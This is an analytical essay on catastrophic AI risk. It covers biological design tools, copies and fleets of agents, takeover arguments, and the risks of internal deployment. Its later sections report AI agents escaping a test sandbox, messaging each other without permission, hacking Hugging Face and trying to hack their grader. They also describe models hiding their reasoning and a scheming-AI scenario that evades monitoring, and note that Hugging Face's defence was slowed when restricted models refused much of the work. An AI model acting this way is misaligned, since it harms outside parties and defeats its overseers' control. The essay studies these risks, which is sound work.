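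Automation has not removed that barrier either. In a project with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments in an automated laboratory. But NTI's experts said such laboratories can automate particular workflows, not the range of tasks a human researcher can handle. *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity* concludes that agents are most useful to groups that already have suitable equipment, especially well-funded ones, because agents plan well but struggle with hands-on manipulation and unclear physical feedback.

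A general system and a narrow model may be more dangerous together than either is alone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, distinguishes two effects in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). General agents could let more people use existing biological capabilities, and agents and biological tools together could let experts create worse threats than before. The Forum also warns that agents may bypass safeguards built into a biological tool, or reconstruct a restricted tool from published papers. An agent might also help a novice build a new narrow tool.

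If a novice needs both a general agent and a design tool, there is no correct way to divide the risk between them. In the table above, removing either one would eliminate most of the novice's chance of success. Defenders of the concentration argument can fairly point out that safeguards on a few general models would block many such novices, but they would not stop an expert team that can operate an open-source design tool without help. *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, by John Halstead of the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that these tools may pose greater risks than chatbots and will probably need a policy of their own.

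### The false alarm of 1983

The biological cases involve someone who wants to cause mass harm, but a narrow system could also contribute to a catastrophe that nobody wanted, as the Soviet false alarm of 1983 shows.

On September 26, 1983, the Soviet Union's new satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, followed by four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command center near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. Relations between the two countries were very tense, as a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Petrov reported a false alarm because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken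 sunlight reflected from high clouds for launches.

The warning system was an automated system with one task, though not AI in the modern sense. It had no goals or weapons, but it could still have contributed to a nuclear war because people had already supplied the missiles, the plans for using them and crews trained to launch within minutes. They lacked only a reason to fire, and a classification error nearly gave them one.

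We don't know how close the world came to war. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and the leaders above him might have waited for radar confirmation even if he had reported an attack. The danger would have been much greater if the warning had triggered a launch automatically, because a narrow system would then have been very nearly enough to cause a war by itself.

A test for dangerous capabilities would not have revealed this risk. The satellites were dangerous because they did their task badly, and a more capable system would have been safer. The risk came from the system's position in the chain of command. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's "efficacy" scale, which accounts for how consequential a system's surroundings are, would capture this better than a measure of skill or generality.

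Part of the blame belongs to the decision to keep nuclear missiles ready to launch at short notice, just as part of the blame for a disaster involving a general agent could fall on the people who connected it to the internet. The important difference is that a warning system can only do damage where people have placed it, while a sufficiently capable general agent might gain access to dangerous equipment that nobody meant it to control.

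### What regulators have assumed

Regulators have disagreed about whether narrow models belong among the most dangerous ones. The UK government said it left AlphaFold and AlphaGo out of its 2023 paper on frontier AI because the paper had a limited focus and such systems can do a smaller variety of tasks. It did not conclude that narrow systems were safe. Officials had written the paper for the summit at which 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration's description of the frontier included specific narrow AI with capabilities that could cause harm.

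A US reporting rule explicitly covered some narrow models. An executive order that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023 required companies to tell the government about the largest models they were training, including their safety test results. The general threshold was 10^26 computing operations, which California later used in SB 53. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

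The largest version of ESM3, the protein design model in the tests by Lee and colleagues, took about 10^24 operations to train. That is ten times the biological threshold but only 1% of the general one, so a rule with only the general threshold would not have covered it. A specialized model can become very good at biology with far less computing power than a general model needs to become good at many things.

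Even the lower threshold left gaps. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions an early demonstration in which researchers made trivial changes to a tool for making molecules less toxic and used it to make them more toxic. The lower threshold would not have applied to a tool trained on chemical data, whatever its size. Thresholds also do not measure how a system is used, so they would not identify a simple warning program connected to nuclear forces.

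President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. As of July 2026, no federal framework required developers to evaluate biological risk before releasing a model, according to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. SB 53 excludes narrow models, so it does not fill this gap for specialized tools.

### Which version of premise 2 survives

Premise 2 is convincing if it covers only loss of control. To resist correction by its operators, an AI system would have to understand its situation, anticipate what people would do and act in several domains, for example by copying itself to other computers and obtaining money. A protein design model can do none of this, however well it designs proteins. A narrow system could malfunction too fast for anyone to intervene, but it would not adapt to keep people from shutting it down afterward. It could also serve as a tool for a general system that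 had escaped control, but the general system would still be the one resisting correction. Even Transformer accepts that the risk of losing control depends on AGI.

Premise 2 is too strong as a claim about all catastrophes. An expert group might use a biological design tool to make a pathogen that it could not have designed otherwise. A faulty warning system might help start a nuclear war. Neither needs a general system, and many systems together could also do gradual harm. The available evidence does not show that either risk is as large as the risk from frontier systems, and current biological tools probably cannot cause a pandemic without much human skill. But premise 2 requires the risk from narrow models to be almost zero, which the evidence does not show either.

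A weaker version of the argument is easier to defend. It holds that narrow models add almost nothing to catastrophic risk unless they work in an exceptionally dangerous domain or help control exceptionally dangerous equipment. This still rules out nearly all the narrow models in use, including parcel sorters and fraud filters, as significant sources of catastrophic risk. Few exceptions have been found so far in biology, where the Global Risk Index gave its red rating to only 13 of more than 1,100 tools released since 2019.

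With this change, catastrophic risk could still be concentrated in a small number of systems, but some of them would be narrow and come from outside the frontier companies. Universities and research institutes produce some of the open-source biological tools that most concern Guerra. A regulator who watched only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would not see who was using those tools. Once a tool's weights are public, its developer cannot take them back.

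## How a single general system could be enough

Premise 3 is that one sufficiently capable general or agentic system could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Its strength depends on what counts as one system. The premise sounds implausible if "one system" means one program on one computer, but less so if it includes every copy of a trained model, since a company can run as many copies as its hardware allows.

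### Weights, copies and fleets

"One AI system" can mean at least four things.

| Meaning | What it is | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | A file of numbers that does nothing until someone runs it | Deleting every copy of the file |
| Running copy | The weights loaded onto chips and working on one task or conversation | Ending the program |
| Agent with tools | A running copy that can act through, for example, a web browser or laboratory equipment | Ending the program or cutting off its tools |
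| Fleet of agents | Many agents, often with the same weights, that divide up a job | Ending all the programs or shutting down their servers |

A single running copy can do roughly as much as one fast worker. The strongest case for premise 3 therefore counts the weights and everything that runs on them as one system.

Fleets of AI agents are already in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports that Claude agents found an unfamiliar enzyme system with only high-level direction from scientists. According to Bassi's *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (2026), around 950 agents searched the DNA database. These agents can be counted as separate systems or as a single one.

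### The copies argument

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI no smarter than people could still overpower humanity by outnumbering it. The argument relies on the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky adapted two estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra:

- Training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 computing operations.
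- Running one copy of it takes 10^14 operations per second.

Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10^16 seconds, or a little over 300 million years. The computation used to produce the model could therefore run about 300 million copies of it for a year. That number is equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population and is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces.

The number of copies of the system that could run at once depends on how long training took. If training took a year, the chips used for it could run about 300 million copies. If the same training took 100 days, it must have used faster chips or more of them, and those chips could run more than a billion copies.

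These figures depend heavily on how much computing each copy needs. Many newer models reason at length before they answer, which takes much more computing per task. If a copy needed 1,000 times as much computing as Karnofsky assumed, the 300 million would fall to 300,000. By Karnofsky's comparisons, that is still more people than Google or Intel employs, but it is the workforce of a large company rather than a large country.

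The developer also needs hardware to run the copies on. The researcher Carl Shulman points out in *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023* that hardware, unlike software, cannot be copied freely. A company that owns its chips could switch them from training to running copies. A company that had rented its chips and spent its whole budget would need more money first, although investors would probably be eager to fund a model that could do most human work.

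In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates fewer copies but a higher speed. He expects that by about 2027 developers could use their training resources to run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. A million such copies could do the work of 10 million to 100 million people, except where they had to wait for the physical world or for slower software.

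The exact number of copies may not matter much. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a response to Karnofsky, finds an AI takeover plausible but doubts that it would require hundreds of millions of copies. Karnofsky describes a world in which people deliberately run very few human-level AIs. One of them might still hack into enough servers to copy itself, recruit a few human allies, earn money and rent more computers. In that scenario the danger comes from the AI's ability to multiply, so security matters more than the initial number of copies.

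### Shared flaws and shared aims

Copies with the same weights have the same skills, so once a developer has trained a model that is excellent at hacking, it can run as many copies as its chips allow. The copies probably share flaws too, so their failures are likely to be highly correlated. A prompt that makes one copy misbehave is likely to work on the others, and if training left the model with a tendency to evade oversight, every copy would have it.

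Copies of one model share weights but may not share aims, because each copy has its own instructions and information. If training produced a model that pursues high scores on whatever task it has, copies that receive a joint score would have a reason to cooperate, but a copy whose task is to catch another's mistakes would score higher by exposing them. If training instead produced a goal about the outside world, such as making one company rich, every copy would work toward the same result. Karnofsky assumes that the AIs would coordinate against people and does not try to show it.

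The best evidence that many agents can act together is an incident from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's internal agents accessed the internet without permission and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that the agents "essentially acted as a fanatically devoted collective", sacrificing themselves for the group's success. They also tried to hack the grader scoring them. The agents were taking part in the same test, so the incident is weaker evidence that copies working for thousands of different customers would unite.

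Shared weights also make a fleet easier to defend against. Testers can learn about all the copies by studying one, and a developer can correct or withdraw every copy it controls. This advantage disappears if someone steals the weights, or if the AI copies itself to computers outside the developer's control.

### From capability to world domination

In the most extreme case, a single system could gain what Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for world domination. The book argues that a superintelligence (an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest) with this advantage could form a "singleton", a world order with only one effective decision-making agency at the highest level.

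The advantage depends on what everyone else has. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a technology that could have let its owner conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. An AI would therefore need both great ability and a large lead over its rivals, which it might gain by automating AI research.

Having such an advantage also does not mean using it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not conquer the world. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* presents Bostrom's view that many of the reasons for human restraint would not apply to an AI. One is that people dislike staking everything they have on a 50% chance of doubling it, because losing everything would hurt more than doubling it would help. An AI that valued every additional unit of resources equally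 would be indifferent to that bet and would accept it with a 51% chance of winning.

The American lead may not have been decisive, because the United States had few bombs in those years and the Soviet Union had just survived enormous losses in the Second World War. The Spanish conquest of Mexico is a better example of a small force defeating an empire, but technology was only part of Hernán Cortés's advantage. He also had thousands of Indigenous allies, and smallpox killed many of his opponents. Technology might not be enough for an AI either, so it might need human allies, and Karnofsky expects that it could recruit them through persuasion, payment or threats.

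### MIRI's version

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the risks of superintelligence for two decades, makes the most pessimistic version of the argument. MIRI's *The Problem*, published in 2025, reaches catastrophe in four steps:

1. AI will not stay at human level for long. Computers have usually gone on to surpass people at tasks they could automate, and AI can help improve AI.
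2. A superintelligence will pursue goals persistently, because completing long and difficult tasks requires it to keep working around obstacles.
3. Its goals will be wrong. Current training methods shape a model's behavior without reliably controlling what it is ultimately aiming for.
4. An AI with the wrong goals will have reason to take resources and remove anyone who could interfere, and it will be able to do so.

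In the fourth step, MIRI predicts a decisive strategic advantage. It asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. They would do about 200 years of thinking every week.

MIRI accepts that technology would not advance 10,000 times as fast, because inventions need testing. Testing could reduce the speedup a great deal. If physical tests take up 10% of a research project's time and more thinking can't speed them up, then doing everything else 10,000 times as fast would finish the project only about 10 times as fast. If tests took up 1% of the time, the project would finish about 100 times as fast, and if they took up 0.1%, about 900 times.

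MIRI expects a superintelligence to reduce the share of time spent on tests by planning carefully, running simulations and working with very small machines or engineered microorganisms, which allow faster experiments. This is plausible for some technologies, but nobody knows how large the reduction could be. A simulation of a new pathogen or weapon is only as accurate as the data behind it, and getting better data may require additional slow experiments.

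The first step is also disputed. MIRI wrote in *The Problem* that AI vastly outperforms people at a task very soon after it can do the task at all. A critic replied in the LessWrong comments that this had not happened in chess, mathematics, essay writing or coding. A defender of the essay conceded that the passage was exaggerated but stood by the broader point that human ability is nowhere near the maximum. The timing matters because several years of human-level AI would give people time to study such systems and use them for defense.

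MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. This is far above the Forecasting Research Institute's median forecasts for an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, though those forecasts did not assume that governments would fail to act.

### Amodei's warning

Amodei's September 2026 essay describes a less extreme but more immediate danger. It argues that a swarm as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. It warns that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and Amodei expects the potential damage to grow as AI becomes more powerful.

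This scenario does not require superintelligence or a decisive strategic advantage. The damage would exceed the $100 billion that Saeri and colleagues gave as an example of catastrophic harm, but it would not necessarily involve mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control over society.

Amodei and MIRI disagree most about what people could do in time. Amodei wants companies to slow down and thinks that even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wrote in his second essay on the subject, published in November, that the right choices can make the risks "very small". MIRI thinks the work might take several generations of researchers and wants a worldwide halt to progress toward superintelligence. If Amodei is right, premise 3 describes what a system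 could do without enough safeguards, and people could avoid much of the risk without a halt.

### Three kinds of outcome

A single system could contribute to several kinds of catastrophe, which require different abilities.

| Outcome | Whose goal it serves | What success requires |
|---|---|---|
| Mass harm | An attacker's or an AI's, or nobody's if it is an accident | Very many deaths, but no control afterward |
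| Takeover by AI | An AI's | Overcoming human resistance and keeping control |
| Takeover by people | The people directing the AI | An obedient AI, and control over everyone who might resist |

Mass harm needs the least capability, because the attacker doesn't have to survive or govern. An AI that released a devastating pathogen and then stopped working would have caused a catastrophe without having a decisive strategic advantage. Takeover by people may need less capability than takeover by AI if they already control an army or a government, but it also needs an AI that follows their orders.

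### Mass harm and access to physical means

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the physicist Michael Nielsen argues that the fundamental danger of superintelligence is the power it would provide, including easier access to dangerous technologies. He thinks many people wrongly dismiss existential risk because they find it implausible that an AI would go rogue. If a person supplies the intent to cause harm, the AI's own goals matter much less.

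The most doubtful step is getting from information to physical harm. For a biological attack, that step is the laboratory work, where AI has helped novices least so far.

Karnofsky replies that an AI could recruit or pay people to act for it and operate robots remotely. Amodei adds that it could control existing laboratory equipment through a computer. An AI might also divide a dangerous project among several contractors, none of whom knew what it was for. These possibilities are a good reason to think that an AI's lack of a body would not protect people indefinitely, but they do not show that current systems can manage such a project. Suppliers could still refuse orders, experiments could fail, and contractors could become suspicious.

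A cyberattack avoids some of these problems because its targets are already online. Even so, several security experts doubt Amodei's scenario. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, Sabin (2026) quotes Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify, who thinks taking over the entire internet would be nearly impossible because its networks and technologies are so varied. Sabin also points out that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a hacking test, their safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous activity, were turned off.

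Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel replies that agents would only need to compromise a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. This answers the objection about variety fairly well, since attackers can do great damage without controlling every computer.

Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organization, raises a different problem. An ordinary botnet can use hijacked devices at little ongoing cost, but an AI swarm also needs a model and a lot of computing power. If the attackers use a commercial model, its provider can monitor them and cut them off. If they use an open-weight model, they still have to pay for computing.

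The agents could try to steal computing power, as in Karnofsky's scenario, but most hijacked home devices could not run a frontier model. The agents would need powerful servers, whose owners might notice the theft. This limit would weaken if developers made capable models efficient enough to run on ordinary computers.

### Takeover by AI and the problem of goals

An AI takeover requires more steps, and the most disputed is that the AI would have a goal that led it to seize control. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, argues that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it. The standard reply is Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. A skilled con artist, for example, may understand a victim's interests well without caring about them.

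The orthogonality thesis shows only that a very intelligent AI could have harmful goals, not that it probably would. Developers do not choose goals at random, and they train their models on human writing and preferences. MIRI's argument therefore also depends on the claim that training tends to produce persistent goals that differ from the ones developers intended.

MIRI illustrates persistence with the chess program Stockfish, which has no desires in the human sense but works around every obstacle its opponent creates. An AI equally persistent in the real world would have reason to avoid shutdown, since it could not finish its task if someone switched it off. According to a review in Lawfare, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI similarly argue that training a mind to succeed also trains it to want things.

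The chess example supports only part of this conclusion. Stockfish never resists shutdown, because its model of the world contains only the game. A general agent's model would include the off switch, but the agent might also have learned to accept correction or to pursue each task only within limits. Amodei has called the idea that AIs will pursue a single narrow goal a "hidden assumption". A commenter on *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a LessWrong response to Amodei's earlier essay, objects that this idea is a carefully argued conclusion. MIRI does argue for it at length, but mostly by analogy.

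The Hugging Face attack is more direct evidence. It shows that training can produce agents that pursue success in ways their developers did not intend. But trying to get a better score is far less ambitious than trying to control the world.

Tests done before an AI is powerful enough to take over might not show how it would behave once it is. The LessWrong debate compares this to raising a dragon in a city. However carefully its keepers study the young dragon, they cannot be sure that what they learn will still apply once it is strong enough to burn the city down. Raising it more slowly would not remove this problem.

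The critic in that debate agreed that the risk could never be zero, but denied that failure was therefore likely. A machine built in America usually works in Australia without having been tested there. A new situation matters only if it differs in a way that affects the result. The critic accepted that gaining real power could be such a difference, because an AI might behave well only while it had no chance of success. Even so, the critic thought three years of near-human AI before superintelligence would make a takeover about a third as likely.

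An AI with the wrong goals would still have to defeat those who resisted it. MIRI argues that it could prepare many approaches at once and would need only one to work. If it had ten independent plans, each with a 10% chance of success, it would have a 65% chance of succeeding with at least one. Real plans would not be independent, since one failed attempt could alert everyone and ruin the others. Franzen adds that people could fight back with comparably powerful AIs. Karnofsky replies that this would not help if those AIs sided with the AI they were meant to fight, which again depends on whether AIs would coordinate.

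### Takeover by people and the resistance of others

People who controlled a sufficiently capable AI might also use it to seize power. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) covers an essay in which Amodei warns that humanity will soon have "almost unimaginable power" and counts AI companies among the risks.

This outcome does not require the AI to develop harmful goals. Progress in making AI obey its operators could even make it easier, unless the AI also refused illegitimate orders. MIRI doubts that anyone could control a superintelligence long enough to use it this way, and says the superintelligence would instead control whoever built it. But that objection doesn't apply to a less capable system that its operators can control, which might still be enough to take over a company or a country.

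Overcoming resistance from other people is the step most in doubt. Someone planning a coup normally needs soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plan. AI could weaken this protection by doing their work, as Kulveit and colleagues warn about automated security forces. Until AI systems can do most of that work, including the physical parts, the plotters will depend on people who can refuse.

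Taking over the world would be much harder than taking over one country. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, pimpale observes that much thinking about AI policy assumes an actor with sufficiently superior AI could disempower every opponent, and examines specific ways this might happen. Malo Bourgon of MIRI said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that an AI as far beyond people as people are beyond ants would probably provide a decisive advantage, because it could develop technologies that are hard to imagine now.

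That may be true of an AI so far ahead of everyone else, but a smaller lead would leave other countries with their armies and nuclear weapons. The plotters would have to disable those weapons or persuade their owners not to use them. They might also have to act quickly, because leading US companies are, according to Amodei, "rarely more than a few months apart".

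## Harm from systems that are never released

Premise 4 is that internal deployment of a system could be enough to cause a catastrophe, even if the developer never releases it. Most products, such as new drugs, harm nobody while they sit in storage, but a company can put an AI system to work as soon as training ends, often with access to valuable code and thousands of powerful chips.

### Why companies keep their best models inside at first

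Companies keep new models internal for a time partly to test them. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it in 2023. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Anthropic then gave it only to a small group of cybersecurity partners, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers.

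AI companies also have commercial reasons not to release a model. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report for the AI safety organization Apollo Research, that these reasons will grow stronger. AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest workers, so a model that could do their job might be worth more to the company than customers would pay for it. A company that expected the first developer of AGI to win most of the market would also have a reason to keep its best model away from competitors.

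These incentives had not prevailed by early 2026. Delaney and colleagues note that the internal period before release has shortened since GPT-4, presumably because companies also need products to sell.

An internal model often has more freedom than a public one. Kwon and Casper (2026) write in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that an internal research agent may be able to read the company's private code, change its experimental code and start training runs, which companies never let a public chatbot do. Staff also use "helpful-only" models, versions that comply with any request, because refusals get in the way of research. Stix and colleagues add that companies have less incentive to invest in safeguards for their own staff, since internal failures do less damage to their reputations.

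### Theft, misuse by insiders and unintended goals

In January 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, argued for something like premise 4 in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. METR argues that testing just before release suits products that mainly endanger their users, such as cars and toys. It thinks powerful AI is more like a dangerous pathogen, which laboratories have to secure long before anyone makes a product from it. The paper describes three ways an unreleased model could harm the public.

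The first way an unreleased model could cause harm is through theft of its weights. A thief could run the model without the developer's monitoring and train away its safeguards. A company can end customer misuse by taking a model off the market, but the weights remain worth stealing for as long as they exist. A model could therefore cause harm without being released, but this does not show that internal deployment is dangerous, because the harm would come from what the thief did with the model. Delaney and colleagues think that stealing an internal model is probably no easier than stealing the private weights of a released one.

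Employees could also misuse an unreleased model, but there are far fewer of them than there are members of the public. Suppose one person in a million would try to cause mass harm if AI could help (an invented rate). ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would include about 800 such people, while a company with 5,000 employees would have about a 0.5% chance of employing any. An insider would have to be vastly more dangerous than a typical malicious customer to pose as much risk. Someone with a helpful-only model and enough computing power to run thousands of copies could be that dangerous, but release still greatly increases the risk of ordinary misuse.

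METR's remaining concern is an AI agent that pursues goals its developer did not intend. It might sabotage research, copy its weights to outside computers or persuade people to help it. This risk depends much less on release, because the agent can cause harm without a malicious customer and may have better tools and more permissions inside the company than outside. A test shortly before release would come too late to prevent harm during internal use. METR still wants companies to run such tests because they can prevent many harms caused by customers, but it also wants them to test for dangerous capabilities before employees use a model widely.

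### A schemer in the research department

In one of two scenarios that Stix and colleagues describe in more detail, a company unknowingly hands much of its research to a "scheming" AI system, one that covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend.

The company gives the system a broad mission to improve AI research. The system cuts the cost of training to a third, so its managers give it more computing power and more freedom. Ethics reviews, legal checks and arguments over its objectives then slow it down. Each time it quietly gets around one of these, its results improve, and training reinforces the habit. Eventually it seeks resources and avoids oversight even when its original mission doesn't require it to. It might hide copies of itself, alter the monitoring software or sabotage safety research that could expose it.

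A system in this position could also shape the models that replace it, and if it sped up research, people would have less time to notice this. But the scenario requires training to reinforce the wrong habits and the company's staff to keep missing the signs. In 2025, Stix and colleagues could cite only cases where models schemed incompetently in controlled experiments.

### Power that outsiders cannot see

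In the other scenario, the AI system does what its users want, but they misuse it. An executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next model and begin to use it for their own ends, either deliberately or as a harmless project gradually expands. The model helps them produce propaganda, find people's psychological weaknesses and plan complex schemes. In the worst case, they use it to seize control of a government.

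The previous section described how AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to join a coup. Secrecy adds to the danger because a government cannot prepare for an AI system it doesn't know exists.

Letting all of a company's employees use its best model means more people can misuse or leak it, but restricting it to the company's leaders means fewer people could notice if those leaders were misusing it. Stix and colleagues recommend tiered access and dedicated oversight bodies inside the company, but those bodies would work for the same leaders unless they had real independence.

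The plotters would still have to act on the outside world eventually, for instance by spending money or spreading propaganda, and other people might notice. The scenario therefore explains more convincingly how a few people could prepare in secret than how they could keep the whole takeover secret.

### The Hugging Face incident

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a voluntary assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, provided some direct evidence about internal systems. It concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small unauthorized operations but could not have made them very hard to stop.

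A few months later, OpenAI's agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face mentioned in the previous section while taking a difficult hacking test in an environment that should have had no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around this restriction, communicated with one another without permission and looked online for the answers. This search led them to break into Hugging Face's systems in July.

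Most of the activity came from an internal research model. In a July update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release this model and had since deactivated it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released the same month, played a smaller part.

These were the main events:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
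| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security investigation after agents overload an internal service, then makes repairs and resumes testing |
| July 9–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who is responsible |
| July 19–20 | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and connect its agents to the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly admits its models' involvement |

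The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset, used accounts on four other online services, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

The attack on Hugging Face could have been more destructive. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the agents' 17,600 actions failed. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report said that whenever the agents issued a destructive command to its cloud systems, they only simulated it. The attack did not improve the agents' test scores. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious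 intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its systems, and OpenAI identified its agents as the cause only after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack. OpenAI already had software that monitors its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but had not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the software would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring during the investigation, when it already knew what to look for.

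The safeguards on public models also hindered the defense. Hugging Face first tried to use Anthropic's models, which were more restricted than the attacking models and refused much of the work, so it switched to an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

### How far the incident supports premise 4

The incident shows that an unreleased system can harm people outside the company that built it, and that the company may be slow to notice. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) also reports that OpenAI had disclosed a separate incident one day earlier, in which a pre-release model escaped its test environment and posted to the software platform GitHub.

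It also makes part of the scheming scenario more plausible. OpenAI later found that during the research model's training, agents increasingly tried to cheat by looking for hidden files and testing the limits of their tools. Training reinforced this behavior, much as Stix and colleagues had imagined. An agent sent the first unauthorized message to another agent on May 12, more than two months before OpenAI understood what was happening.

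But the agents were trying to get test answers, not lasting power. Some refused to take part in the attack, and a few tried to stop others from transferring private data. Once OpenAI understood the problem, it could stop the tests and restrict access to the research model. The agents had acted against OpenAI's wishes, but OpenAI had failed to stop them mainly because it hadn't noticed. In a full loss of control, operators cannot stop or correct an AI system even when they try.

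The incident did not come close to a catastrophe. It is much better evidence that agents can escape a test environment than that they could kill very many people or resist a determined effort to shut them down. OpenAI nevertheless called it a "warning shot" and paused some of its training, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

The incident also suggests that safeguards matter more than whether a model is on the market. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to break into computer systems could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software instead of the internal setup. A company can use many of the same protections internally, and OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in this kind of training or testing. Some risk is hard to avoid, because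 testing a model's full hacking ability requires switching off the safeguards that would make it refuse.

### Employees' fears about unreleased models

Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* (Axios, November 24) that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest models can be safely released. According to the article, these models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some have also hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it, which would make the kind of monitoring OpenAI relies on less useful. Some insiders expect to find a solution, while others want companies to stop training new models.

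Mills relied on more than two dozen anonymous sources. That is a large number, but outsiders cannot check what the sources saw, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. The article is better evidence of serious disagreement inside the companies than of exactly how dangerous the models are.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt it. Anthropic had also delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security.

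Anthropic's answer comes close to endorsing premise 4. It also raises a problem with a proposal Mills describes, to reserve future frontier models for internal use. This would keep the models away from malicious customers, but it would not prevent another incident like the one in July. If companies did this routinely, outsiders would know least about the models the companies considered most dangerous.

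The article is also some evidence against the idea that a few people could gain power in secret, since it shows that alarmed employees do talk to reporters. This protection would weaken if companies gave fewer people access to their best models or replaced employees with AI.

### Which rules cover internal use

Some rules apply when a company releases a model, while others apply to the company as it develops and uses one. A release gives regulators a clear date and a product to examine. But a rule triggered by release cannot prevent harm during training or internal use, and it never applies to a model that is never released.

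| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Coverage of a model that is never released |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Safety plans, confidential risk summaries and incident reports |
| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models | Disputed |
| June 2026 US framework | Voluntary | None publicly known |
| MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress | Not subject to its requirement for approval before release |
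| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies |

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). It requires public reports on individual models only when they are released, but its other duties fall on the developer. Large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, their safety plans must also cover the security of unreleased weights, so the law addresses theft too.

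The law leaves much of the detail to the companies and, as Delaney and colleagues note, sets no minimum standard for their plans. Companies must review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" internally, but Kwon and Casper point out that the law doesn't define that term, so it is unclear whether a hacking test on a research prototype would count. The summaries that companies send to the state, normally every three months, need not include the underlying test data, and nobody independently verifies them. The summaries are also exempt from California's public records law, according to Plural Policy, a legislation-tracking service.

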